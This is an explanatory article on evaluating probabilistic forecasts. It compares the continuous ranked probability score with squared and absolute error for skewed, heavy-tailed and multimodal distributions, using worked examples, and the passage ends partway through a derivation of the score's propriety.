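# The continuous ranked probability score compared with point-error metrics for skewed, heavy-tailed and multimodal forecasts

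## What is a predictive distribution, and how can a forecast of one be scored?

A forecast can be a single number, called a point forecast, or a whole probability distribution, called a predictive distribution. A small coffee roaster might make a point forecast that it will sell 113 kilograms next month. A predictive distribution would instead assign probabilities to every possible sales figure, so it would also give the chance of selling less than 50 kilograms or more than 200. Forecasters now routinely issue predictive distributions for the weather, floods, renewable energy, financial risk and epidemics.

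A point forecast can be scored by the gap between it and the outcome. The usual measures are the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE), which average the squared and absolute gaps. A distribution is harder to score because the forecast is a curve and the outcome is one number. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a common solution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe it as the most popular score in meteorology for numerical quantities.

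### Describing a distribution

One way to draw the roaster's predictive distribution is as a density, a curve over all possible sales figures that is higher where outcomes are more likely. Probabilities are areas under this curve, so the chance of selling between 100 and 150 kilograms is the area between those two values. The total area is 1. The height of the curve at a single point is not a probability.

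The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the same information in another form. Its value F(x) is the probability that sales are at most x, so it rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. If F(100) is 0.50 and F(150) is 0.79, the probability that sales are between 100 and 150 kilograms is 0.29. The inverse of the CDF gives quantiles, the values below which a given share of the probability lies. In this forecast the 90% quantile is 190 kilograms, so a roaster who stocks that much should run out in about one month in ten.

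The mean, median and mode can each summarize the distribution as a single number. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the 50% quantile, with equal chances of a higher and a lower outcome. The mode is the value where the density peaks. In this example, sales follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithm follows a bell curve. The mode is 78 kilograms, the median 100 and the mean 113. Each is a defensible forecast of how much coffee the roaster will sell, though the mean is about 45% higher than the mode.

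### Skewed, heavy-tailed and multimodal forecasts

The choice would not matter if sales followed a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, since its mean, median and mode coincide. Its density is

f(x) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)),

and only two numbers in this formula can vary: the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Those two numbers therefore fix everything else. The 95% quantile, for example, always lies at μ + 1.645σ. Other shapes do not compress so well.

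A distribution is skewed if it stretches further on one side than on the other. The coffee forecast is skewed to the right, because sales cannot fall below zero but can go far above the average in an exceptional month. Its mean is 113 kilograms and its standard deviation is 60 kilograms. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give a 3% chance of negative sales and only a 0.1% chance of sales above 300 kilograms, compared with 1.4% in the skewed forecast.

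In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls slowly as the value grows. Suppose the chance of an insurance claim exceeding x shrinks in proportion to 1/x², which gives a tail index of 2. A lower index means a heavier tail. Doubling the threshold makes a claim above it only four times rarer. Under a normal distribution, by contrast, an outcome more than six standard deviations above the mean is over a million times rarer than one more than three above it. The standard deviation is infinite when the tail index is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite when the index is 1 or less.

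A multimodal distribution has more than one peak. Suppose the roaster has one very large customer, who is equally likely to renew a contract or to leave. Sales will be about 150 kilograms if the customer renews and about 50 if not, give or take 10 in either case. The mean is 100, but the chance of landing within 10 kilograms of it is only about 3 in 100,000. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would make that chance 16%. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) illustrates the problem with an artificial two-peaked dataset, in which the mean typically lies far from the observed points and a symmetric interval around it covers mostly empty space.

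Real data often combine several of these features. In sales data for thousands of Walmart products, Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, found many periods with no sales and strong overdispersion, meaning that the counts vary more than a simple model of random purchases would predict.

### Scoring a distribution against one outcome

Suppose the roaster sells 210 kilograms this month, when the log-normal forecast gave a 7% chance of selling more than that. The forecast may have been poor, or the month may have been unusual, and one outcome is not enough to tell which. Nobody observes the true distribution, and, as Landsgesell and colleagues point out, an evaluator has only the forecast and the outcome.

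The way around this is to score many forecasts and average the results. A scoring rule is a formula S(F, y) that gives a number to a predictive distribution F once the outcome y is known. Lower scores are better here, although some of the literature uses the opposite sign, including the standard reference, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Two forecasters must predict the same cases for their average scores to be comparable, because some places and seasons are easier to predict. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores across different sets of cases can confuse an easy task with a skilful forecaster. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, suggests subtracting one forecaster's score from the other's case by case, since the spread of these differences helps to show how much of the gap between their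 averages could be luck.

Not every formula is fit for this purpose. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when outcomes really follow the distribution G. A scoring rule is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G,

so that the true distribution gets the best expected score. It is strictly proper if nothing else ties with the truth. The squared error of the forecast mean, for instance, is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean does equally well. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

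Under an improper scoring rule, a forecaster can expect to gain by misreporting. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of someone who believes an event has a 60% chance and is penalized by the absolute gap between the announced probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). Announcing 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.48, while announcing 65% gives 0.47. The best announcement is 100%, with an expected penalty of 0.40. Squaring the gap removes the incentive to exaggerate, since announcing 65% instead of 60% then raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425.

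Whole distributions are open to the same problem. Lindgren describes an early attempt to improve on squared error by adding the forecast's own variance, as a penalty for vagueness. If the forecast has mean μ_F and standard deviation σ_F, and the truth has μ_G and σ_G, the expected score is

σ_G² + (μ_G − μ_F)² + σ_F².

The flaw in this score is that a forecaster minimises it by getting the mean right and setting σ_F to zero, which amounts to claiming no uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery found the same flaw in the "predictive model choice criterion", which was attracting interest among statisticians at the time.

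Strictly proper rules avoid these problems, and a few are widely used. The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events and is the squared difference between the forecast probability and 1 or 0. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred, so doubling that density lowers the score by 0.69. Probability placed near the outcome does not improve this score, a property that some statisticians defend and others dislike. Among online forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The CRPS applies the Brier score to the event "the outcome is at most x" at every threshold x and adds up the results.

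### Calibration and sharpness

A score condenses performance into one number, but forecasters usually also want to know what they are getting wrong. Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and the frequencies with which things happen. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other stated probability. Users can take calibrated forecasts at face value, as Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) put it in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. Sharpness is how concentrated a predictive distribution is. One can measure it without observations, for example by the width of the interval that contains the central 90% of the probability.

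Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed what has become the usual goal, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharpness alone is not enough because anyone can issue narrow distributions that turn out wrong. On the definition above, an interval is calibrated only if its stated probability matches how often it contains the outcome, so a 90% interval that catches 99.9% of outcomes is miscalibrated. Landsgesell and colleagues remark that a huge, vague interval can be perfectly calibrated because the truth almost always falls inside it, but this holds only if the interval's stated probability is equally high.

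The standard check for calibration is the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the value of the forecast CDF at the outcome, F(y). If the roaster sells 150 kilograms, the PIT value is F(150) = 0.79, so the outcome is at the 79% quantile of the forecast. When forecasts match the true distribution, a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10% quantile, another tenth between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on. A histogram of many PIT values should therefore be flat.

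If the PIT histogram isn't flat, its shape suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. A U shape usually means the distributions are too narrow, so too many outcomes land in the extremes. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope suggests bias. If forecasts run too low, for example, PIT values pile up near 1. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bars generally adequate, though the survey *Forecasting* (2020) advises choosing the number carefully when there are few outcomes. With 50 outcomes and 20 bars, each bar would hold two or three outcomes on average, and random bumps would be easy to mistake for a pattern.

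The PIT needs adjusting for counts such as unit sales, because a single value can have a large share of the probability. *Forecasting* recommends a randomised PIT. If a forecast gives a 40% chance of selling nothing and the shop sells nothing, the evaluator draws the PIT value at random between 0 and 0.4. An ensemble is a set of simulated or sampled outcomes that together represent a predictive distribution. For ensembles, the equivalent is a histogram of how often the real outcome falls at each rank among the members.

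A flat histogram is still weak evidence of a good forecast. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a "climatological" forecast, which predicts Seattle's maximum temperature on 4 July by issuing the historical distribution of 4 July maximums every year. This forecast is calibrated while the climate holds steady, because outcomes over many years follow the historical record. But it is often not sharp, and it is the same before a heatwave as before a cold front.

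Gneiting and colleagues quantified this in a simulation with 10,000 rounds. In each round they drew a "state of the atmosphere" μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the long-run distribution of outcomes. Two other forecasters know μ but misuse it. The "unfocused" forecaster issues an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted one unit up or down. The other follows an example by the meteorologist Hamill and picks at random among three faulty forecasts: one too high, one too low and one too wide.

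| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

All four PIT histograms were essentially flat, even though Hamill's forecaster is wrong in every round. The interval widths and the two scores do distinguish the forecasters, and both scores rank the ideal forecaster first and the climatological forecaster last.

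The ideal and climatological forecasters differ in the information they use. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) gives an example from weather prediction, in which a system that uses only historical averages and an idealised model that makes perfect use of current observations are equally calibrated by the PIT, and differ in sharpness entirely because of the information each uses. Strictly proper scores reflect that difference. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that a forecaster who has extra information and uses it optimally will get a better expected score than one who makes optimal use of less.

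That guarantee covers only forecasters who use their information perfectly, which real forecasters seldom do. When every available forecast is flawed, two proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that this disagreement can persist even with unlimited data. An evaluator therefore has to choose a rule whose penalties suit how the forecast will be used.

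## What do squared and absolute errors measure, and what do they miss?

For point forecasts x₁, …, xₙ and outcomes y₁, …, yₙ, the formulas for the two point errors are

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²  and  MAE = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

MAE has the same units as the outcome, so a coffee roaster can read an MAE of 43 as an average miss of 43 kilograms. MSE is in squared kilograms, so many people report its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), which ranks forecasters the same way as MSE.

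Squaring errors gives large misses much more weight. *Error measures*, a chapter of a demand forecasting textbook, has an example in which sales alternate between 10 and 12 units for ten months. One forecast is always 11. Another follows the zigzag but is always half a unit too low, and it has the lower MAE (0.5 against 1) and MSE (0.25 against 1). If sales in one of the slow months had been 20 instead of 10, the zigzag forecast would still have the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8), but it would have the higher MSE (11.25 against 9).

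### Why squared error points to the mean and absolute error to the median

Suppose the outcome Y has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a forecaster must choose a single number c. Write Y − c as (Y − μ) + (μ − c), square it and take the expectation. The cross term vanishes because Y − μ averages zero, which leaves

E[(Y − c)²] = σ² + (μ − c)².

The expected squared error of a point forecast c is σ² + (μ − c)², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the outcome. The mean minimizes it, because σ² does not depend on c and the second term is zero when c = μ. This requires a finite variance. If the tail index is 2 or less, the expected squared error is infinite for every forecast, and a few huge outcomes can dominate the MSE in any real sample.

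For absolute error, imagine raising c by a tiny amount d. The error grows by d if the outcome is below c, which has probability F(c), and shrinks by d if the outcome is above. The expected error therefore changes by about

d · (2F(c) − 1).

The slope of the expected absolute error is negative while F(c) is below one half and positive once F(c) is above it, so the error is lowest at the median. The distance of the outcomes from c doesn't affect the slope. If the largest possible outcomes became ten times larger, the mean would rise but the median would not change. The pinball loss penalizes misses on one side more than on the other, which moves the lowest point to a different quantile.

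For a symmetric distribution, the mean and median coincide, so the same point forecast is best under both squared and absolute error. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* states that this happens only under symmetry, which is slightly too strong. For example, an outcome that is 0, 4 or 5 with probability 20% each and 8 with probability 40% has an asymmetric distribution, but its mean and median are both 5.

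### The name "mean absolute deviation"

*Error measures* uses "mean absolute deviation", or MAD, as another name for MAE. Elsewhere in statistics, the phrase usually means the average distance of data from their own mean, which measures spread and involves no forecast. If a roaster sells 80, 90, 100, 110 and 170 kilograms in five months, the mean is 110 and the mean absolute deviation is 24. A forecaster who came within 2 kilograms every month would have an MAE of at most 2. The MAE would be 24 if the forecast were 110 every month.

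Some writers measure deviations from the median instead, which gives 22 here. MAD can also stand for the *median* absolute deviation, as it does in Hodson (2022), *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*. This version is the middle value of the distances from the median, which is 10 in this example. Statisticians often multiply it by 1.483 to make it comparable to a standard deviation.

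### A skewed outcome can reverse the ranking

A log-normal outcome whose logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a median of 1, a mean of e^(1/2), or about 1.65, and a variance of e(e − 1), or about 4.67. Three forecasters know this distribution exactly, but one reports its mode, one its median and one its mean.

| Point forecast | Value | Expected MAE | Expected MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
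| Mode | 0.37 | 1.32 | 6.31 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.13 | 5.09 |
| Mean | 1.65 | 1.26 | 4.67 |

The MSE column follows from the formula above. For the median forecast, the MSE is 4.67 + 0.65² = 5.09. In the MAE column, the median forecast's expected absolute error is the distribution's mean times the probability that a normal variable lies within one standard deviation of its mean, or 1.65 × 0.683 = 1.13. For the mean forecast, it is twice the distribution's mean times the probability that a normal variable lies within half a standard deviation of its mean, or 2 × 1.65 × 0.383 = 1.26.

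The forecaster who reports the median ranks first on MAE, and the one who reports the mean ranks first on MSE. All three forecasters have the same information and beliefs, so the rankings reflect only which number each chose to report.

The reversal is often small. In the roaster's less skewed forecast from earlier, with a median of 100 kilograms and a mean of 113, the median has an expected MAE of 43.4 and the mean 44.7. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) gives another mildly skewed example, where the absolute error is 0.192 at the median and 0.195 at the mean, and the squared error is 0.062 at the median and 0.060 at the mean. The paper acknowledges that these differences "may not be impressive". *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study of how methods rank on average, which also found only small discrepancies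 between the common error measures.

Averages like that can hide the cases where the choice matters most, such as items that rarely sell. *Error measures* considers products whose monthly sales follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events, with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units. The median is zero for all three. For the slowest seller, forecasting zero gives an expected MAE of 0.05, while forecasting the correct mean gives 0.095, almost twice as much. A shop that chose its forecasting software by MAE would get a constant forecast of zero and might never stock the product. The expected MSE is still lower for the mean forecast, but only slightly, at 0.0500 compared with 0.0525 for the zero forecast.

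### Why asking for "some" forecast is not enough

People who request a forecast seldom say whether they want a mean, a median or something else. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argued that asking for "some" point forecast and then scoring it with "some" error measure "is not a meaningful endeavor". The practice was common. In the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Gneiting counted 32 articles that summarized forecasting performance with an average error. Squared error appeared in 21 of them, absolute error in 10 and absolute percentage error in 8, and some articles used more than one.

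Gneiting demonstrated the problem with a simulated asset whose value each day is the square of a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The distribution's variance changes daily, and the asset's value averages 1 in the long run. A "statistician" knows each day's variance and forecasts the asset's true mean for that day, an "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The table below shows their average errors over 100,000 days. The last row is for someone who knows each day's distribution and picks the best forecast for each error measure.

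| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best forecast for the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician is the most skilled of the first three forecasters but ranks first only on squared error, because the outcomes are skewed. About 68% of outcomes fall below the day's mean, and the median is only 0.455 times the mean. A constant forecast of 0.05 can therefore have a lower absolute error than the true mean. If the statistician reported the median instead, their absolute error would fall to 0.86 without any new information about the asset.

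Dividing the absolute error by the outcome gives the absolute percentage error, which can become very large when the outcome is close to zero and which favours low forecasts. In the simulation, the best forecast under this measure is as close to zero as possible (Gneiting used 10⁻¹⁰). *Error measures* reports a similar result for an ordinary die, where forecasting the average roll of 3.5 gives an expected percentage error of 71%, while forecasting 2 gives 52%. Gneiting cites three business surveys from 1995 to 2007 in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error.

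Gneiting proposes two remedies. The organizer can announce the error measure in advance, so that forecasters can work out the best number to report. Or the organizer can ask for a specific feature of the distribution and use an error measure that is *consistent* for it, meaning that reporting that feature gives the lowest expected error. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. In a competition with several targets, participants should be free to submit a different number for each.

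Some features of a distribution, such as the mode and the variance, have no consistent error measure (Thorarinsdottir, 2021, *Forecast evaluation II*). The mean has many, but squared error is the only one, apart from rescaling, that depends only on the gap between forecast and outcome. The true mean is the best forecast under all of these measures, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts of it differently. It is therefore safer to announce the error measure as well as the target.

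### Two outcomes, three forecasts and one score

Even a well-chosen target can hide most of a forecast. Suppose the result will be either 0 or 10, with equal chance, and three forecasters issue predictive distributions:

- half the probability on 0 and half on 10;
- a uniform distribution from 0 to 10;
- certainty that the result will be 5.

The half-and-half forecast is exactly right. The uniform forecast spreads all its probability over values between 0 and 10, and the certain forecast rules out both possible outcomes. All three have a mean of 5. The uniform and certain forecasts also have a median of 5. Any number from 0 to 10 is a median of the half-and-half forecast, and the usual convention is to take the midpoint, which is also 5. The outcome is always 5 away from that value, so all three forecasts have an MSE of 25 and an MAE of 5.

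The tie would remain if the evaluator had used a different convention and picked 0 or 8 as the median, because any number c between 0 and 10 has an expected absolute error of c/2 + (10 − c)/2 = 5.

The differences between these forecasts would matter to someone who has to act on them. If a result above 6 would cause a shortage, the half-and-half forecast gives a 50% chance of one, the uniform forecast 40% and the certain forecast zero. The CRPS does distinguish them, because it compares the whole CDF with the outcome.

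Landsgesell and colleagues use a two-peaked dataset to extend this example to a relationship between two variables. For each input, the outcomes cluster around two separate curves, and the conditional mean (the mean outcome for that input) lies in the gap between them. They gave the dataset to TabPFN v2.5, a neural network that predicts a full distribution for data in tables, and its predicted density closely followed both clusters. A model that reported only the mean of that density would have the same MSE. Regression benchmarks for models like TabPFN rely mostly on RMSE and similar point measures.

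Landsgesell and colleagues also tried several versions of a conformal predictive system, a method that builds a distribution from the past errors of a prediction. None recovered the two clusters. The method assumes that errors follow the same pattern whatever the input, which is false in this dataset.

Two clusters may mean that the model lacks a variable. If the roaster knew whether the largest customer would renew, the two peaks in the sales forecast would become one. Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a forecaster has to work with the available data.

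### Point errors as scoring rules for distributions

An evaluator can turn MSE and MAE into scoring rules by reducing each predictive distribution F to its mean or median:

SE(F, y) = (mean(F) − y)²  and  AE(F, y) = |median(F) − y|.

Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that squared and absolute error are proper but not strictly proper scoring rules. Squared error cannot distinguish between distributions with the same mean, and absolute error cannot distinguish between distributions with the same median. The three forecasts of 0 or 10 are an extreme case.

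Gneiting proved a general version of this result: any consistent error measure becomes a proper scoring rule when the evaluator applies it to the matching feature of the forecast. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) also makes clear that the match is essential. Suppose an evaluator scores the absolute error of each forecast's *mean*, and outcomes follow the log-normal distribution with median 1. A forecaster who submits the true distribution has an expected error of 1.26, while one who shrinks the distribution until its mean is 1 has an expected error of 1.13. The rule is improper because the forecaster can get a better expected score by understating the mean.

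Adding a useful term for spread is hard, as the flawed predictive model choice criterion showed. *Properization* (2018) describes a general way to repair improper scoring rules by replacing each submitted distribution with the report that would score best if the submitted distribution were true. For the predictive model choice criterion, that report has the same mean and no variance, so the repair removes the spread term and leaves only squared error.

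Pic and colleagues discuss a proper rule that does use the variance, the Dawid–Sebastiani score:

2 log σ_F + (μ_F − y)² / σ_F².

When the result is either 0 or 10, this rule gives the half-and-half forecast 4.22, the uniform forecast 5.12, and the certain forecast an infinitely bad score. But a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 also gets 4.22, even though it puts a 32% chance on a result below 0 or above 10. The rule uses only the mean and variance, so a forecast with one peak gets the same score as a forecast with two if their means and variances match.

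### When a point error is enough

MSE and MAE are still the right choice for some purposes. Landsgesell and colleagues call point estimates "valid, well-understood targets", but object to reporting a single number without checking whether it describes the distribution.

Some users need only a mean or a median. A roaster budgeting for a year of beans needs means, because the monthly means sum to the mean for the year. Twelve months with a mean of 113 kilograms give expected sales of about 1,360 kilograms, while adding up twelve medians of 100 would give 1,200. A buyer who loses the same amount for each kilogram over or under needs the median. For these users, a score for the whole distribution could wrongly rank a forecaster with better tails above one with a better mean.

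Point errors are also easy to explain. Pic and colleagues consider them essential partly because it is clear which feature of a forecast they check. *Error measures* describes proper scoring rules for full distributions, by contrast, as "highly abstract and very hard to interpret".

There is also a case where MSE loses nothing at all. Suppose the errors are independent and all follow one normal distribution with mean zero and a known standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the probability density that a model gives to the data is then

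−n log(σ√(2π)) − Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² / (2σ²).

Only the last sum depends on the forecasts. Hodson points out that the model with the lowest MSE is therefore the most likely one, other things being equal. MSE also ranks forecasters in the same order as the logarithmic score, because the point forecast and σ together determine the whole distribution. The same argument favours MAE when errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal.

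Hodson concludes that neither squared nor absolute error is inherently better, and traces the dispute back more than two centuries. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that squared error was optimal for normally distributed errors, but he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often worked better in practice, where observations tend to include outliers.

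Taking logarithms can sometimes make skewed data closer to normally distributed. Hodson gives the example of flow in rivers that never run dry, which is roughly log-normal. But this changes the target, because the best forecast of the logarithm under MSE is its mean, which converts back to the median flow rather than the mean. Logarithms are also undefined when the flow is zero.

Vrugt (2024), in *Distribution-Based Model Evaluation and Diagnostics*, argues that point errors lose little information when the predictive distributions are normal and much more when they are not. But the loss is small only if the spread is also known and constant. Suppose the roaster's sales are normal with a mean of 100 kilograms every month, and a standard deviation of 5 in most months but 40 in December. One forecaster knows this, and another uses a standard deviation of 12.5 all year, which is about right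 on average. Both forecasts have a mean and median of 100, so they tie on MSE and MAE. For December, the first forecaster's 90% interval is 34 to 166 kilograms, and the second's is 79 to 121.

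## How does the continuous ranked probability score work?

The CRPS compares the forecast CDF with the outcome y. To make the two comparable, it treats the outcome as a CDF as well: a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at y, which is what someone who knew the outcome in advance would have forecast. At each value x, take the gap between the two curves, square it and integrate:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

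Here 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise, and the integral runs over the whole number line. The best possible score is 0, which requires a forecast that put all its probability on the observed value y.

### The two-outcome example by hand

The half-and-half, uniform and certain forecasts of a result that is either 0 or 10 all had an MSE of 25 and an MAE of 5. Suppose the result is 10. The step function is then 0 below 10 and 1 from 10 upwards. All three forecast CDFs are 0 below 0 and 1 from 10 upwards, so only values of x between 0 and 10 contribute to the integral.

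- The half-and-half CDF is flat at 0.5. The squared gap is 0.25 over a length of 10, which gives 2.5.
- The uniform CDF is x/10. The integral of x²/100 from 0 to 10 is 3.33.
- The certain CDF is 0 up to 5 and 1 after that. The squared gap is 1 over a length of 5, which gives 5.

The scores are the same if the result is 0, because each forecast is symmetric around 5. The correct forecast now ranks first and the certain forecast last.

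A normal forecast with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 scores about 3.01. Its Dawid–Sebastiani score is the same as that of the half-and-half forecast. The normal forecast beats the uniform one, despite the probability it puts below 0 and above 10. Between 0 and 10 its CDF rises only from 0.16 to 0.84, so it stays closer to the correct value of 0.5 than the uniform CDF, which rises from 0 to 1.

### Why the gap is squared

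Many explanations call the CRPS the area between the two curves. That is true only for a point forecast, where the gap is always 0 or 1 and squaring changes nothing. For any other forecast the area is larger than the CRPS, and it measures something else. If X is a random draw from the forecast, then

∫ |F(x) − 1{x ≥ y}| dx = E|X − y|,

which is the expected distance from the draw to the outcome. To see why, think of |X − y| as the length of the stretch of values between X and y. A value x below y is in that stretch if X ≤ x, which has probability F(x). A value x above y is in it if X > x, which has probability 1 − F(x). Either way, the probability equals the gap between the curves, so adding up the gaps gives the expected length.

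In the two-outcome example, the area is 5 for all three original forecasts, so they tie, as they did under MSE and MAE. Half of the draws from the half-and-half forecast match the result and half miss it by 10, for an average miss of 5. The uniform draws also miss by 5 on average, and the certain forecast always misses by 5.

The area is also an improper score. A forecaster minimizes the expected area by claiming certainty at the median, because no other value is closer to the outcome on average. For the coffee roaster's log-normal sales, which have a median of 100 kilograms, the true distribution has an expected area of 62.6 kilograms, while a claim that sales will be exactly 100 has an expected area of 43.4. Squaring the gap reverses the order, giving the true distribution an expected CRPS of 31.3 and the certain claim 43.4.

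Powers higher than the square fail in the opposite direction. If the penalty were the cube of the gap, someone who believed there was an 80% chance of selling at most 150 kilograms would minimize their expected penalty by announcing 67%, whereas with the square they would minimize it by announcing 80%.

The CRPS is the volume of a solid. At each x, the solid's cross-section is a square whose side is the gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution function and the step function that rises from 0 to 1 at the observed value.

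The score also depends on squaring probabilities rather than distances. Gneiting and Raftery consider an alternative that squares the distance between each forecast quantile and the outcome, then averages over all quantile levels. This gives E(X − y)², the squared error of the forecast's mean plus the forecast's variance, which is the same formula as the flawed predictive model choice criterion. It scores the half-and-half forecast 50, the uniform forecast 33.3 and the certain forecast 25, the reverse of the correct order.

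### Distance to the outcome, minus half the spread

The CRPS can also be written without an integral. Let d be the gap |F(x) − 1{x ≥ y}| at some value x. Then

d² = d − d(1 − d),

and d(1 − d) equals F(x)(1 − F(x)) whether the step function is at 0 or 1. Integrating d over all x gives E|X − y|, as before.

For the other term, take two independent draws from the forecast, X and X′. A value x separates them if one draw is at most x and the other is above it, which has probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). The integral of F(x)(1 − F(x)) is therefore half the expected distance between the two draws, and

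CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

For the two-outcome example, this gives the same scores as the integral:

| Forecast | Expected distance to the result | Half the expected distance between draws | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Normal, mean 5, standard deviation 5 | 5.83 | 2.82 | 3.01 |
| Uniform | 5.00 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Certain of 5 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

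The CRPS penalizes forecasts that are too wide. Widening a forecast increases the second term, which is subtracted, but widening it too far increases the first term by more. A forecast split evenly between −10 and 20 has an expected distance of 15 from the result and an expected distance of 15 between draws. Its CRPS is 15 − 7.5 = 7.5, three times that of the earlier half-and-half forecast. Without the factor of one half, both forecasts would score 0.

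### Brier scores at every threshold, pinball losses at every quantile

At a single threshold x, F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. The squared difference between F(x) and the observed result (1 if the outcome is at most x, 0 otherwise) is the Brier score for that event, so the CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds.

In the two-outcome example, the half-and-half forecast gives a 50% chance that the result is at most 2, so its Brier score at that threshold is 0.25 whether the result is 0 or 10. The uniform forecast gives a 20% chance, so its Brier score is 0.04 if the result is 10 and 0.64 if it is 0, for an average of 0.34.

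Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, built the score by imagining an experimenter who picks a threshold and pays an expert according to the probability the expert gave to an outcome below it. An expert who does not know the threshold does best by reporting an honest probability for every possible one. The payment would depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of threshold, so Matheson and Winkler integrated over all thresholds. They noted that an experimenter could instead draw one threshold at random, but preferred to pay the average.

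For a yes-or-no event coded as 1 or 0, the forecast CDF is flat between 0 and 1, so the CRPS equals the Brier score.

There is a matching form for quantiles. Write q(α) for the forecast's α quantile, so that q(0.9) is the 90% quantile. The pinball loss at level α is

- α · (y − q(α)) if the outcome is above the quantile;
- (1 − α) · (q(α) − y) if the outcome is below it.

The CRPS is twice the integral of this loss over all levels α from 0 to 1. At a threshold x below the outcome y, the squared gap is F(x)², which equals the integral of 2α from 0 to F(x). This integral covers the levels whose quantiles q(α) are at most x. When these integrals are added up over all thresholds below y, each level with q(α) below y contributes 2α for every threshold between q(α) and y, which makes 2α · (y − q(α)) in total. By the same argument, each level with q(α) above y contributes 2(1 − α) · (q(α) − y) over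 the thresholds above y.

The half-and-half forecast has a quantile of 0 at every level up to 50% and a quantile of 10 at every level above. When the result is 10, only the lower levels incur a loss, which is 10α at level α. The integral of 10α from 0 to 0.5 is 1.25, and doubling it gives 2.5 again.

The pinball loss at the 50% level is half the absolute error of the median, so the factor of 2 makes them equal. The CRPS is thus an average of doubled pinball losses, one of which is the median's absolute error. Pic and colleagues explain that this average is more informative than any one of its parts because the full set of thresholds or quantiles determines the whole distribution. A Brier score checks the forecast at only one threshold, and a pinball loss checks it at only one quantile.

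### Why the true distribution gets the best expected score

Suppose outcomes follow the true CDF G. At a threshold x, the indicator 1{x ≥ Y} is 1 with probability G(x) and 0 otherwise, so its mean is G(x) and its variance is G(x)(1 − G(x)). The expected squared error of any number is the variance plus the squared distance from the mean. Applying this to the forecast probability F(x) gives

E[(F(x) − 1{x ≥ Y})²] = (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)).

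Integrating over all thresholds gives the expected CRPS:

E[CRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

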